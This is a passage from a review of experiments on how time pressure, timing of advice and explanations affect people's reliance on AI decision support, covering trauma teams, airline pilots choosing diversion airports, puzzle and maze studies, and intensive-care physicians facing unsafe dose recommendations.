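In radiology, the image is complete before the doctor opens it, so the system can work out its advice beforehand. In a trauma room, the team is still gathering information as it measures the blood pressure, examines the abdomen and repeats the measurements, and the system receives each finding at the same time as the team or later. The delay comes from the examination, so a faster computer would not shorten it.

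The designer must therefore choose how much information to wait for. Suppose a recommendation made halfway through the examination is right 70 per cent of the time and reaches 90 per cent of clinicians before they move on, while one made at the end is right 90 per cent of the time but reaches only 66 per cent of them, about the share in the experiment.

| | Clinician sees correct advice | Clinician sees wrong advice |
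|---|---|---|
| Halfway through | 63% | 27% |
| At the end | 59% | 7% |

The early recommendation gives slightly more good advice and about four times as much bad advice. It might still be the better choice if a two-minute delay could kill the patient, or if the team tends to commit to a wrong plan early. Waiting is better if a mistaken transfusion is the greater danger.

The system could also help the team judge whether to wait. One clinician described weighing whether to delay neurosurgery until a CT scan was available. Mastrianni and colleagues propose that a system could estimate how likely the scan is to change the recommendation, how long it will take and how the patient's condition may change in the meantime. A message such as "Scan in 6 minutes, unlikely to change advice" takes two seconds to read and covers when to act as well as what to do. The experiment did not test such a message.

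### What pilots wanted before an emergency

Unlike trauma teams, pilots have hours of normal flight in which to prepare. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first three of the eight interviews about diversion airports introduced in the first section. The interviewers wanted to learn how pilots would cope with a system that might be missing something important, so they asked the pilots to imagine that the best-looking airport lay in a no-fly zone that the system had no information about.

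The pilots refused to weigh up their trust in the system during an emergency. One said that such a system "occupies me more than making the decision myself", and another expected anything with so much influence on a decision to recognise a no-fly zone. Across all eight interviews, Zhang and colleagues found that seven pilots would use the system only if it was reliable, which helps explain their refusal.

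Six of the eight nevertheless said they would double-check the system, and five would make their own decision before consulting it. These answers are compatible if the two kinds of checking take different amounts of time. Judging whether a system is trustworthy means thinking about its data, its limits and what it may have overlooked. Comparing its answer with a decision already made takes only a glance, at least when the two agree. Pilots who already have a plan can therefore check it against the system's advice even when time is short.

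Pilots try to have a plan ready before they need to divert. One recalled an incident involving Nice in which the crew used no tools at the moment of decision and "just executed our plan". The same pilot had experienced only four or five diversions in twelve years and doubted that colleagues would rely on a system they used only for diversions. Support during normal flight would let them get to know the system before they had to rely on it. But these were opinions about mock-ups that the pilots could not operate themselves. Five of the eight also preferred the version that ranked airports, mainly because it was less cluttered and made good options easier to see.

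### Recommendations compared with continuous support

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested the idea with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Thirty were first officers and two were captains, with a median of 2,500 flying hours. Each sat alone at an Airbus A320 flight simulator with a tablet that showed a map and a table of nearby airports. The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight:

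- The *baseline* group could open the table only in an emergency, and it contained no AI advice.
- The *recommendations* group could also open it only in an emergency. The system ranked the airports, recommended up to three, and used yellow and red to mark criteria that an airport barely met or failed.
- The *continuous support* group had the table throughout the flight, with coloured marks on possible problems such as a wet runway. When an emergency occurred, the marks changed to suit it, but the system never recommended an airport.
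- The *combined* group had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

A hand-tuned scoring formula ranked the airports, so this was a test of how pilots use advice rather than of machine learning. Every pilot faced the same three emergencies in the same order: an engine failure during the climb from Geneva towards London, a passenger's heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and a power cut that closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing.

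The system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle in the first emergency and Casablanca in the second, and almost all pilots chose these airports with or without its advice. The third emergency contained a trap, because the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative to Hamburg, without accounting for the many other flights that would divert there and fill it up. The researchers had told pilots that the system considered only what was in the table.

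| Group | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved after the engine failure, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | None |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The recommendations group was the only one to choose Hanover significantly more often than the baseline group. It chose Hanover six times as often, but with eight pilots in each group, the 95 per cent interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39. Six pilots chose Hanover with recommendations alone and three with the combination, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment is reasonable evidence that recommendations can narrow what pilots think about, but weak evidence that earlier support prevents that narrowing.

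Half of the continuous support group also chose Hanover, although the system had not recommended anything to them. The display had marked slightly wet runways in red at several other airports, including Berlin. Pilots in the baseline group saw the same runway reports without the colour and dismissed them with little or no comment. Some pilots who saw the red marking leaned towards Hanover even though they considered the other runways safe. Context can therefore influence a decision as a recommendation does, and pilots may be less wary of it.

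After the engine failure, pilots decided significantly faster with continuous support or the combination than with the baseline. Recommendations alone fell just short of significance (p = 0.066), and the three AI versions did not differ significantly from one another. In the heart attack scenario, the combined group decided 82 seconds faster than the recommendations group, but this difference also fell short of significance (p = 0.073). No version was clearly faster when Hamburg closed, because pilots had plenty of time and used it.

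The pilots' spoken thoughts suggest why the combination of earlier context and a recommendation was quick to use in the heart attack scenario. Several had already picked out Casablanca in case they needed to land urgently, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the same recommendation without the earlier context had to check it first.

Many of the pilots' questions could also have been answered before take-off. Seventeen pilots wanted to know what the system's figures covered, such as whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve. Far fewer asked how it weighted the criteria. The answer to the fuel question is the same on every flight, so it belongs in training, where it uses none of the time budget.

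### Does early support only move the reading?

The clock started when pilots called up the system or switched it to emergency mode, and stopped when they announced an airport. Reading during normal flight did not count, so the combined group's 82-second saving applies to the emergency, not to total reading time.

The total time could well go up. A pilot who looks at the display for ten seconds every ten minutes spends 240 seconds on it during a four-hour flight, nearly three times the saving, and almost every flight ends without a diversion. This is still worthwhile if a second in cruise matters much less to the pilot than a second in an emergency. Pilots already check nearby airports using printed weather reports and several separate systems, so a display that collects this information may replace work rather than add to it.

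The experiment probably overstated the benefit of early support, however. Each scenario began only a couple of minutes before the incident, and the pilots knew they would soon have to choose an airport. In the fourth hour of an uneventful night flight, a pilot may not have looked at the table for some time. A stricter test would begin the emergency after a long quiet period and record how much each pilot had read by then.

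Early support also worked less well when the event differed from what pilots had prepared for. After the engine failed, they spent several minutes securing it, and by then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reorient themselves. When Hamburg closed, most had prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed a nearby airport that suited the airline and its passengers. Only the heart attack was the kind of emergency they had planned for, and they had no other task to complete before deciding.

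A display could make up for some of this. The system in the experiment put a black border around marks that appeared because of the emergency. It could use the same border for whatever had changed while the pilot was busy with the engine, so the pilot would need to read only the changes. When an event leaves half a minute, even that may be too much to read, and early context helps only if the operator remembers it. A trauma team has less to remember because it prepares from what the ambulance crew reports before the patient arrives.

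### Detail after the event

Detail saved for later review takes no time during the emergency, but knowing that a record exists can influence an operator's decision. A pilot told Storath and colleagues that a screenshot from a certified system could help defend a decision in court. That gives a pilot who doubts a recommendation a reason to follow it anyway. Clinicians in the trauma study worried about the opposite case, a record showing that they went against the AI and the patient came to harm. Both concerns push operators towards over-reliance, and Mastrianni and colleagues recommend that hospitals settle who is responsible for such decisions before they adopt a system.

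The record also needs to include when the advice appeared and when the operator decided. In the trauma experiment, a log without times would list 103 decisions alongside correct advice that the clinician had never seen. Anyone reviewing the wrong decisions among them would conclude that the clinician had overruled the system.

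## How time pressure changes reliance on advice

A person who is short of time may follow advice because that is quicker than working out the answer, or ignore it because judging it also takes time. Experiments with older automated aids offer evidence of both. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid more and did as well as it or better. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* reports two experiments in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage. Time pressure brought no overall benefit in these experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite them as a case of people relying on an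 aid less when time is short.

### Prescribing for aliens against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues studied how time pressure changes reliance on AI advice, using a version of the alien puzzles that Lage and colleagues had used to time readers. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of if-then rules, and the participant prescribed one medicine. Some rules led to an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, which another rule linked to a medicine. Each alien had two acceptable medicines. The one that addressed more of the symptoms scored 1, the other scored 0.5, and all remaining medicines scored 0.

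The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, the second-best 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, for an accuracy of 0.70. Its explanation named the intermediate symptom that led to the medicine. For example, it recommended tranquillisers because the alien had low blood pressure. Every condition with AI advice included such an explanation, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation.

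The researchers assigned each participant to one of four conditions:

- *No AI*: the participant solved the puzzles alone.
- *Advice first*: the recommendation and explanation appeared with the puzzle.
- *Answer first*: the participant answered alone, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change the answer.
- *Mixed*: each puzzle came with one of these three arrangements at random.

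Two clocks created the time pressure. One counted down the work period, and the other gave participants 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange when ten seconds remained and red at zero. In the answer-first arrangement, participants then had another 20 seconds to reconsider. Nothing happened if they overran, so they felt hurried but could still answer.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the clocks. Over-reliance was the share of cases in which a participant gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best. When the advice came first, over-reliance rose from 0.51 without clocks to 0.56 with them, which was not significant (p = 0.13). But the design may have hidden part of the effect. Participants who began without clocks behaved differently in their second shift without them, because they kept the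 faster pace they had adopted under pressure.

The second experiment therefore used separate groups. The 316 participants each worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks throughout or without them. In the table, the mean without clocks comes first and the mean with clocks second.

| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | None possible |
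| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Mixed | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

This time, over-reliance in the advice-first condition rose significantly (p = 0.008). Without clocks, the three AI conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or over-reliance. With clocks, accuracy remained similar across the three, but advice-first was the fastest and produced the most over-reliance. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that advice-first offers the best balance of accuracy and time under pressure, and Mastrianni and colleagues interpret the result the same way.

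Accuracy fell little because the extra over-reliance affected few puzzles. Over-reliance rose by 18 percentage points, but only on the 40 per cent of puzzles where the AI did not recommend the best medicine, so the increase affected about 7 puzzles in 100. In some of those, the participant accepted the second-best medicine and still earned half a point. Following the AI more readily also helped whenever it was right. The over-reliance figure of 0.59 probably overstates how often people accepted a wrong medicine, since half of the recommendations it covers would have worked. A doctor who quickly accepts an adequate treatment may be using the time well.

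Whether it is better to give advice first depends on how much harm a mistake does. At the average speeds in the table, a person under pressure completes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with advice first and 22 when answering first. Advice first earns the person about 22 points instead of 17, but the person also follows about seven poor recommendations instead of four. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a queue of minor cases. For one irreversible decision, the 14 seconds saved help only if the operator can use them.

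The luggage experiments led to the opposite advice, because an aid reduced the damage from time pressure only if its recommendation came after the person's own assessment. The tasks may explain the difference. An alien puzzle takes most of a minute to solve, so seeing an answer early saves a lot of work, whereas a person can form an opinion about an X-ray in a few seconds. A controller's task of judging whether two aircraft on the radar will conflict may be more like the luggage task, and a pilot's task of comparing diversion airports may be more like the puzzles.

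Swaroop and colleagues also found that showing advice selectively can increase over-reliance. Without time pressure, participants in the mixed condition over-relied more on advice that came with the puzzle than participants who always received it that way. Earlier researchers called this the *scarcity effect*. It did not appear under time pressure, perhaps because over-reliance was already high. Operators might therefore trust a system too much in quiet periods if it gives advice only in selected cases.

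### People who over-rely tend to keep doing so

People differ widely around these averages. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into a more over-reliant half and a less over-reliant half. A person's half in the first ten minutes predicted their half in the last ten, both with and without clocks (p < 0.0001 in both cases).

In the first experiment, a participant's behavior in the first shift predicted over-reliance in the other three if that shift had clocks, but not if it had none. These groups were small, with 59 and 41 people. Still, a trainer who watches how someone uses advice in a relaxed session may learn little about how that person will use it in an emergency. None of the personality traits that the researchers measured with questionnaires significantly predicted over-reliance.

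The half of participants who over-relied less on the AI did better with its support than either unaided participants or the AI alone, while the other half did not. This is partly true by definition, because someone who follows fewer poor recommendations makes fewer mistakes. But when the researchers sorted participants by their over-reliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten, the pattern mostly held.

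Swaroop and colleagues infer that a system could tailor its support to the person and the case. Under time pressure in the mixed condition, over-reliant participants scored about 55 per cent on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70 per cent when they had to answer first, though answering first took longer. Other participants scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. A system could therefore ask over-reliant people to answer first on hard cases and show everyone else the advice immediately.

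The researchers derived this scheme from their data afterwards and did not test it on new people. A working version would also have to identify hard cases in advance, and they suggest using the AI's uncertainty to do this. It would slow some operators down in the most difficult moments, when they may not have time for a first answer.

### When checking is worth the time

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that over-reliance is a strategic choice, not an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, often without being aware of it. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. Many earlier studies found no such reduction, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that checking the explanations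 in those studies took about as much effort as doing the task.

A simple rule shows how time enters into this choice. It is an illustration of the argument and does not come from the study:

checking pays if q × d × L > c × t

Here q is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that checking reveals the error, L is the harm avoided by catching it, c is the harm caused by each second of delay, and t is the number of seconds checking takes. As an invented example, suppose that one recommendation in ten is wrong, checking reveals three in ten of these errors, and catching an error avoids 100 units of harm. The expected gain from checking is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3 units.

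| Situation | Expected gain | Cost of checking | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second check, c = 0.2 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Ten-second check, c = 0.5 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Four-second check, c = 0.5 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Four-second check that reveals half as many errors, c = 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | No |

Time pressure raises c, so a check that is sensible in a quiet hour can be a mistake in an emergency. The designer can make the explanation quicker to check, but this helps only if the short version still exposes errors. In this example, the four-second version breaks even when d is 0.2, so the explanation can lose up to a third of its power to reveal errors before it stops being worth reading. The two-reason sepsis message was quick to read but did not show the reading most worth questioning.

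The rule also shows why a high rate of over-reliance does not prove bad judgement. In the second row, an operator who accepts the advice unchecked will sometimes be wrong but does better on average than one who checks. Checking is worth more when the operator already has some reason to doubt the advice. If the operator's own view differs from the recommendation and the chance of an error is 40 per cent, the expected gain from checking rises to 12 units, which justifies a check of up to 24 seconds at c = 0.5.

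The rule treats each second of delay as equally harmful, but a pilot with eight seconds left gains nothing from a ten-second check. It also assumes that checking never does harm. Suppose that checking leads the operator to reject one right recommendation in 50, with the same loss of 100 each time. Nine recommendations in ten are right, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.8 units, which reduces the gain from 3 to 1.2. Checking is then no longer worthwhile, even in the first row. EUROCONTROL's case for always obeying TCAS commands is based on the same risk.

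### What the maze experiments support

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 paid online participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was the path it had supposedly taken, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The first study compared small, medium and large mazes. In the large mazes (50 by 50 squares), drawing the path on the maze reduced over-reliance compared with naming only the exit. It made no difference in the small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, and no clear difference in the medium ones, where the researchers had expected a benefit.

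The form of the explanation also affected over-reliance. In the second study, participants over-relied more with a list of directions ("left, up, right") than with the drawn path, and an additional analysis found the list no better than no explanation. The list contained the same information, but participants had to trace it through the maze step by step. In the third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version over-relied.

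That last result is hard to reproduce outside a maze. The software could colour the path because it could detect the illegal move. A system that could detect its own errors that reliably would not show operators the wrong recommendation. Anyone can also check whether a path through a maze works by following it. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that feature attributions such as Shapley values do not necessarily show whether the output is right. In terms of the rule, d was high for the mazes and may be low for many explanations in use.

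In the fifth study, participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation as well for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation of a medium maze than of an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. So people valued explanations more when they saved more work. However, none of the five studies imposed a deadline, so they support the account's claims about effort, but applying it to time pressure is still an inference.

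### Higher stakes and more care

If people weigh costs against benefits, they should check more carefully when an error costs more. Consistent with this, the fourth maze study found less over-reliance when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite. Fifty-two online participants examined images of invented creatures for signs of a bone disease, helped by an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases and gave no explanations. In one group, the disease was mild and participants could earn a £1.50 bonus for reaching 75 per cent accuracy. In the other, it was life-threatening and they could earn £4.50 for reaching 90 per cent. The high-stakes group took longer over their decisions with AI support, yet followed wrong advice more often. People who took longer were more likely to resist wrong advice only when the stakes were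 low.

The two results are consistent if effort helps only when it can reveal an error. A person who works harder at a maze will eventually find the exit, but looking longer at an ambiguous image may only make them less sure. Johnson suggests that this uncertainty led participants to defer to the AI. If so, telling operators how much depends on their decision will not make them better at catching errors unless they also have something they can check.

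### More time and a two-word warning

People may also fail to correct wrong advice because they anchor on the AI's answer. *Deciding Fast and Slow*, by Rastogi and colleagues, tested whether more time helps. Forty-seven online participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a course. They first practised on 15 cases with the correct answers, and the researchers told them that the AI was 85 per cent accurate.

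In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, so that participants had the knowledge to spot the error. Participants disagreed with these reversed predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds per case, and 67 per cent when they had 25 seconds. The data are compatible with an increase of 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In the other cases, disagreement stayed near 10 per cent however long participants had, so the extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree with any prediction.

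A second experiment with 479 people divided the time according to the AI's confidence. When the AI was unsure, participants had 25 seconds, and when it was confident, they had 10. One group also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high". The most telling cases were those in which the AI was both unsure and wrong:

| Group | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
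| Same time for every case | 36.4% |
| Random time | 36.2% |
| Time by AI confidence | 37.5% |
| Time by AI confidence, with label | 43.8% |

Wrong advice lowered participants' performance by about 25 percentage points in these cases. Extra time without the label reversed almost none of that drop, while extra time with the label reversed about a quarter. No group had the label without the extra time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the label would help on its own. Even so, a label such as "low confidence" takes half a second to read, and from it the operator can tell that q in the checking rule is high before starting to check.

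Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, between 61 and 62 per cent, because gains in some cases offset losses in others. A short deadline does not always make people more likely to follow advice. When the AI was confident, participants whose time depended on its confidence, but who saw no label, agreed with it in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 88 per cent in the groups with constant or random time. The first group had only 10 seconds for these cases, so anchoring should have made them agree more. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants had come to distrust the AI, since they had time to think only when it was at its weakest.

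### A time limit with three kinds of explanation

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) varied the time limit and the explanation. Its 302 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than guessing. They gave an answer, saw the AI's judgement, and then answered again. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them.

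One group saw no explanation. A second saw words highlighted by LIME, a feature-attribution method, according to how they influenced the AI's output. A third saw a text by ChatGPT. The researchers had given ChatGPT the AI's verdict and asked it to justify that verdict in under 50 words. ChatGPT could therefore argue for either side, and its text had no connection with how the AI had reached the verdict.

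Every participant worked under three pressure conditions. In the baseline, a right answer earned 50 cents. In the second, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the third, a right answer earned 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money made people slower but hardly more accurate. They spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer considering the advice. The threat's effect on reliance depended on the type of explanation. With highlighting, people accepted correct advice more often than at baseline and rejected wrong advice about as often, but with the generated text they became worse at both.

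The time limit reduced accuracy and made people in all three groups less likely to reject wrong advice. "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it," one participant wrote. But with either kind of explanation, people under the limit also accepted right advice less often, whereas simple deference would have made them accept both more often. They may no longer have had time to use the explanation to tell right advice from wrong, although the differences were small and the researchers did not test each one separately.

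Participants in the timed condition took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 in the baseline, although they were free to use the other ten. As in the alien puzzles, feeling short of time affected people before the time ran out. A countdown added to a display to help operators manage their time may therefore lead them to leave some of it unused.

### Workload from hard decisions

A difficult decision can also overload an operator, even when the deadline stays the same. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, had people identify objects in blurred and distorted pictures while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Participants had six seconds to answer alone and six more after seeing the AI's answer, which was right 80 per cent of the time. In half of the trials, a heat map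 showed which areas of the picture had influenced the AI.

The researchers estimated workload from two brain rhythms, one that strengthens at the front of the head as mental demands rise and one that weakens further back. They used the ratio of the two to sort each person's decisions into low and high workload, and analysed results from 34 people.

Under high workload, the odds that a participant resisted wrong advice were about a tenth of those under low workload (odds ratio 0.10, interval 0.03 to 0.21). Acceptance of correct advice did not change significantly. So participants changed their answers more readily but were poor judges of when to do so, rather than following the AI blindly. People with AI support did better than unaided people or the AI alone under low workload, but worse than the AI alone under high workload.

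The heat maps had no significant effect at either level. Zhang and colleagues point out that a heat map often looks sensible even when the AI is wrong, because it highlights the right object and only the AI's name for it is wrong. A path drawn through a maze does show where the error is, which may be why explanations helped with hard mazes but not with hard pictures.

Workload in this experiment came from unclear pictures, and everyone had the same six-second limit. An operator in an emergency usually has a difficult decision, a deadline and several other tasks at once, and the experiment does not show how these combine.

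### From paid volunteers to trained operators

Swaroop and colleagues could fix the AI's accuracy, show the same kind of puzzle hundreds of times and change only the time pressure, which is not possible in real emergencies. The rise in over-reliance when advice came first is therefore good evidence that time pressure can cause over-reliance. The size of that rise is much weaker evidence of how strongly time pressure would affect pilots or emergency physicians.

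One difference between the alien puzzle participants and trained operators is prior knowledge. Everything participants needed to solve a puzzle was on the screen, and the rules were new each time, so they could not use experience to see an answer at a glance. Swaroop and colleagues note that people may therefore have reasoned slowly and deliberately throughout. A trained operator often already has an answer when the advice arrives, as many clinicians did in the trauma experiment.

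The AIs in these experiments also made more errors than would be acceptable in a cockpit. Forty per cent of recommendations in the alien puzzles were suboptimal, and half of those in the hotel study were wrong. If an operator's system is wrong once in a thousand times, the expected gain from the check in the earlier example falls from 3 units to 0.03. The loss from an error would have to be 10,000 units instead of 100 for the check to be worth as much. Losses that large may well be realistic in aviation, but the operator would go through hundreds of checks without finding anything, which makes it hard to keep checking carefully. Experiments in which the AI fails every few minutes can't show how people behave after months of good advice.

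The stakes are also lower than in an emergency, since a volunteer who accepts a wrong answer loses at most a few dollars. Johnson's result suggests that higher stakes may not improve judgement, but he raised them only by offering a larger bonus and describing a more serious disease, and both groups rated the task as equally important.

There is some direct evidence that time pressure also affects how professionals rely on advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI and with and without a time limit. The AI's estimates influenced theirs more under the time limit. Wrong advice did not overturn correct assessments more often under the limit, but when it did overturn them, the resulting estimates were further from the truth than without the limit. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

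## Whether explanations help experts catch bad advice

Trained operators can recognise some wrong recommendations from their own knowledge. To show that explanations help them recognise more, an experiment has to include wrong advice and compare experts who see an explanation with experts who don't. The experts also have to work under time pressure for the results to apply to emergencies.

### Prescribing in intensive care

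Doctors treating sepsis in intensive care decide how much fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Serious errors in either dose can be fatal, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient, and doctors given the same information prescribe very different amounts.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe for patients taken from American hospital records. For each patient, a doctor saw one of four displays: the records alone, the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, doses suggested by an AI system, or the AI's doses with an explanation. The system, AI Clinician, was trained on the records of 17,083 patients.

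The AI's suggestion shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with the records alone. When the suggestion came with an explanation, the average shift was 85 millilitres an hour. The shift in the vasopressor dose was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case with every display, and the experiment had no stated time limit.

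This does not prove the explanation was useless. A good explanation would make doctors follow right advice more and wrong advice less, and these two effects could cancel out in an average. The experiment had no agreed correct doses, so it could not detect either effect.

But the explanation did not show why a patient should get the suggested dose, which is what a doctor would most want to question. AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests doses for each group. The explanation listed the five readings closest to the group's average, which showed a doctor only why the system had put the patient in that group. Several doctors commented that the listed readings did not seem physiologically plausible. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.2 and senior doctors at 2.0. These ratings did not predict how closely a doctor followed the explained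 advice.

### Unsafe doses at the bedside

The same research group then ran an experiment with deliberately unsafe advice (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). In it, 38 physicians made a simulated ward round of six sepsis patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The physicians examined each patient and prescribed doses for the next hour, then saw an AI recommendation on a large screen and could change their prescription.

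The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe by suggesting extreme doses. One unsafe recommendation sharply increased the vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and whose blood pressure was already high. Four explanations surrounded every recommendation:

- how much better the system rated this dose than the alternatives
- how the dose would change the predicted risk of death
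- the five most important readings
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked were looking. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. The physicians looked at each explanation about 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that could be chance in a group this small. They also did not look significantly more at the chart or the monitor after seeing an unsafe recommendation, so they do not seem to have investigated what was wrong with it.

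The physicians may not have needed to consult the explanations, because each had already chosen a dose and an extreme recommendation would have stood out against it. For a given patient, the researchers also showed the same explanations with the safe dose and the unsafe one, so even a careful reader would have found no sign of the error in them. The experiment therefore tests whether physicians turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, not whether a well-made explanation would help them if they did.

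Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but how useful they found each type did not correlate with how often they looked at it. Looking is an imperfect measure of use, since a bar chart takes fewer glances to understand than a paragraph. Still, a supplier who reports only that physicians liked an explanation has not shown that they used it.

### How often physicians stopped the advice

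The researchers also asked physicians whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The physicians said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The abstract's 92 per cent rejection rate for unsafe advice includes physicians who did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Festor and colleagues assume the colleague would have rejected it. All the physicians saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show how many unsafe doses they would have stopped without them.

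Physicians stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations, which matters more when unsafe advice is rare. In the experiment, one recommendation in three was unsafe. Suppose instead that a hospital's system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are unsafe. At the same rates, physicians would stop about 8 of the unsafe recommendations and 287 of the safe ones, so fewer than 3 in 100 of the stopped recommendations would be unsafe. Physicians would probably stop fewer recommendations as they came to know a reliable system, but they might also miss more of the unsafe ones.

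Other people can also help catch an error. Physicians wanted a second opinion in 40 per cent of cases before seeing the AI's advice, 57 per cent after unsafe advice and 36 per cent after safe advice. Junior physicians wanted one much more often than senior ones. A second opinion does not require anyone to understand the AI, but it takes time and a senior colleague must be free to give it.

Colleagues can also persuade physicians to accept bad advice. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse, following a script, tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, accepted a dose they had planned to stop.

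Festor and colleagues state that there was no time pressure, and the physicians in the eye-tracking analysis took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. The errors were also extreme, so the 83 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often physicians would catch errors that look reasonable.

Experts do much worse with less obvious errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians working without AI on difficult cases chose the best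 treatment, as judged by five sepsis experts, only 47 per cent of the time. A clinician whose own answer is wrong can't use it to recognise bad advice. A good explanation could help most in these cases, but the bedside experiment did not include them.

Research on other medical decisions is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites one in which clinicians who were given explanations were better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But it lists that same study among three that found over-reliance or a related bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, another review, found that whether the AI was right and clinicians' existing views of AI had more consistent effects than explanations did.

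### Pilots and the landing planner

Two NASA experiments with airline pilots tested explanations of diversion advice. Both used software that estimates the risk of diverting to each nearby runway, based on the weather, the route, the approach and the landing conditions. Pilots can misjudge these risks. In an earlier simulator study of the software, many preferred a long runway to a shorter one with better weather, and those who chose the long runway tended to crash. An explanation might therefore help pilots correct their own errors as well as notice the software's.

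The first experiment in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) tested 12 commercial pilots on six diversion scenarios, presented on slides with no time limit. The pilots ranked the diversions from best to worst. The first level of explanation gave only basic information, such as the weather and runway length. The second added the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, and the third added reasons, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing. Pilots trusted the planner significantly more with the reasons than with the basic information alone, and all 12 preferred the version with reasons. One said it had helped him catch something he would have missed.

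In half of the scenarios, the planner lacked a fact that the pilots had. In one, a passenger was seriously ill, but the planner did not account for medical facilities. The table shows how closely the pilots' rankings matched the planner's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| | Basic information | With chance of success | With reasons as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had the relevant facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
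| Planner lacked a key fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

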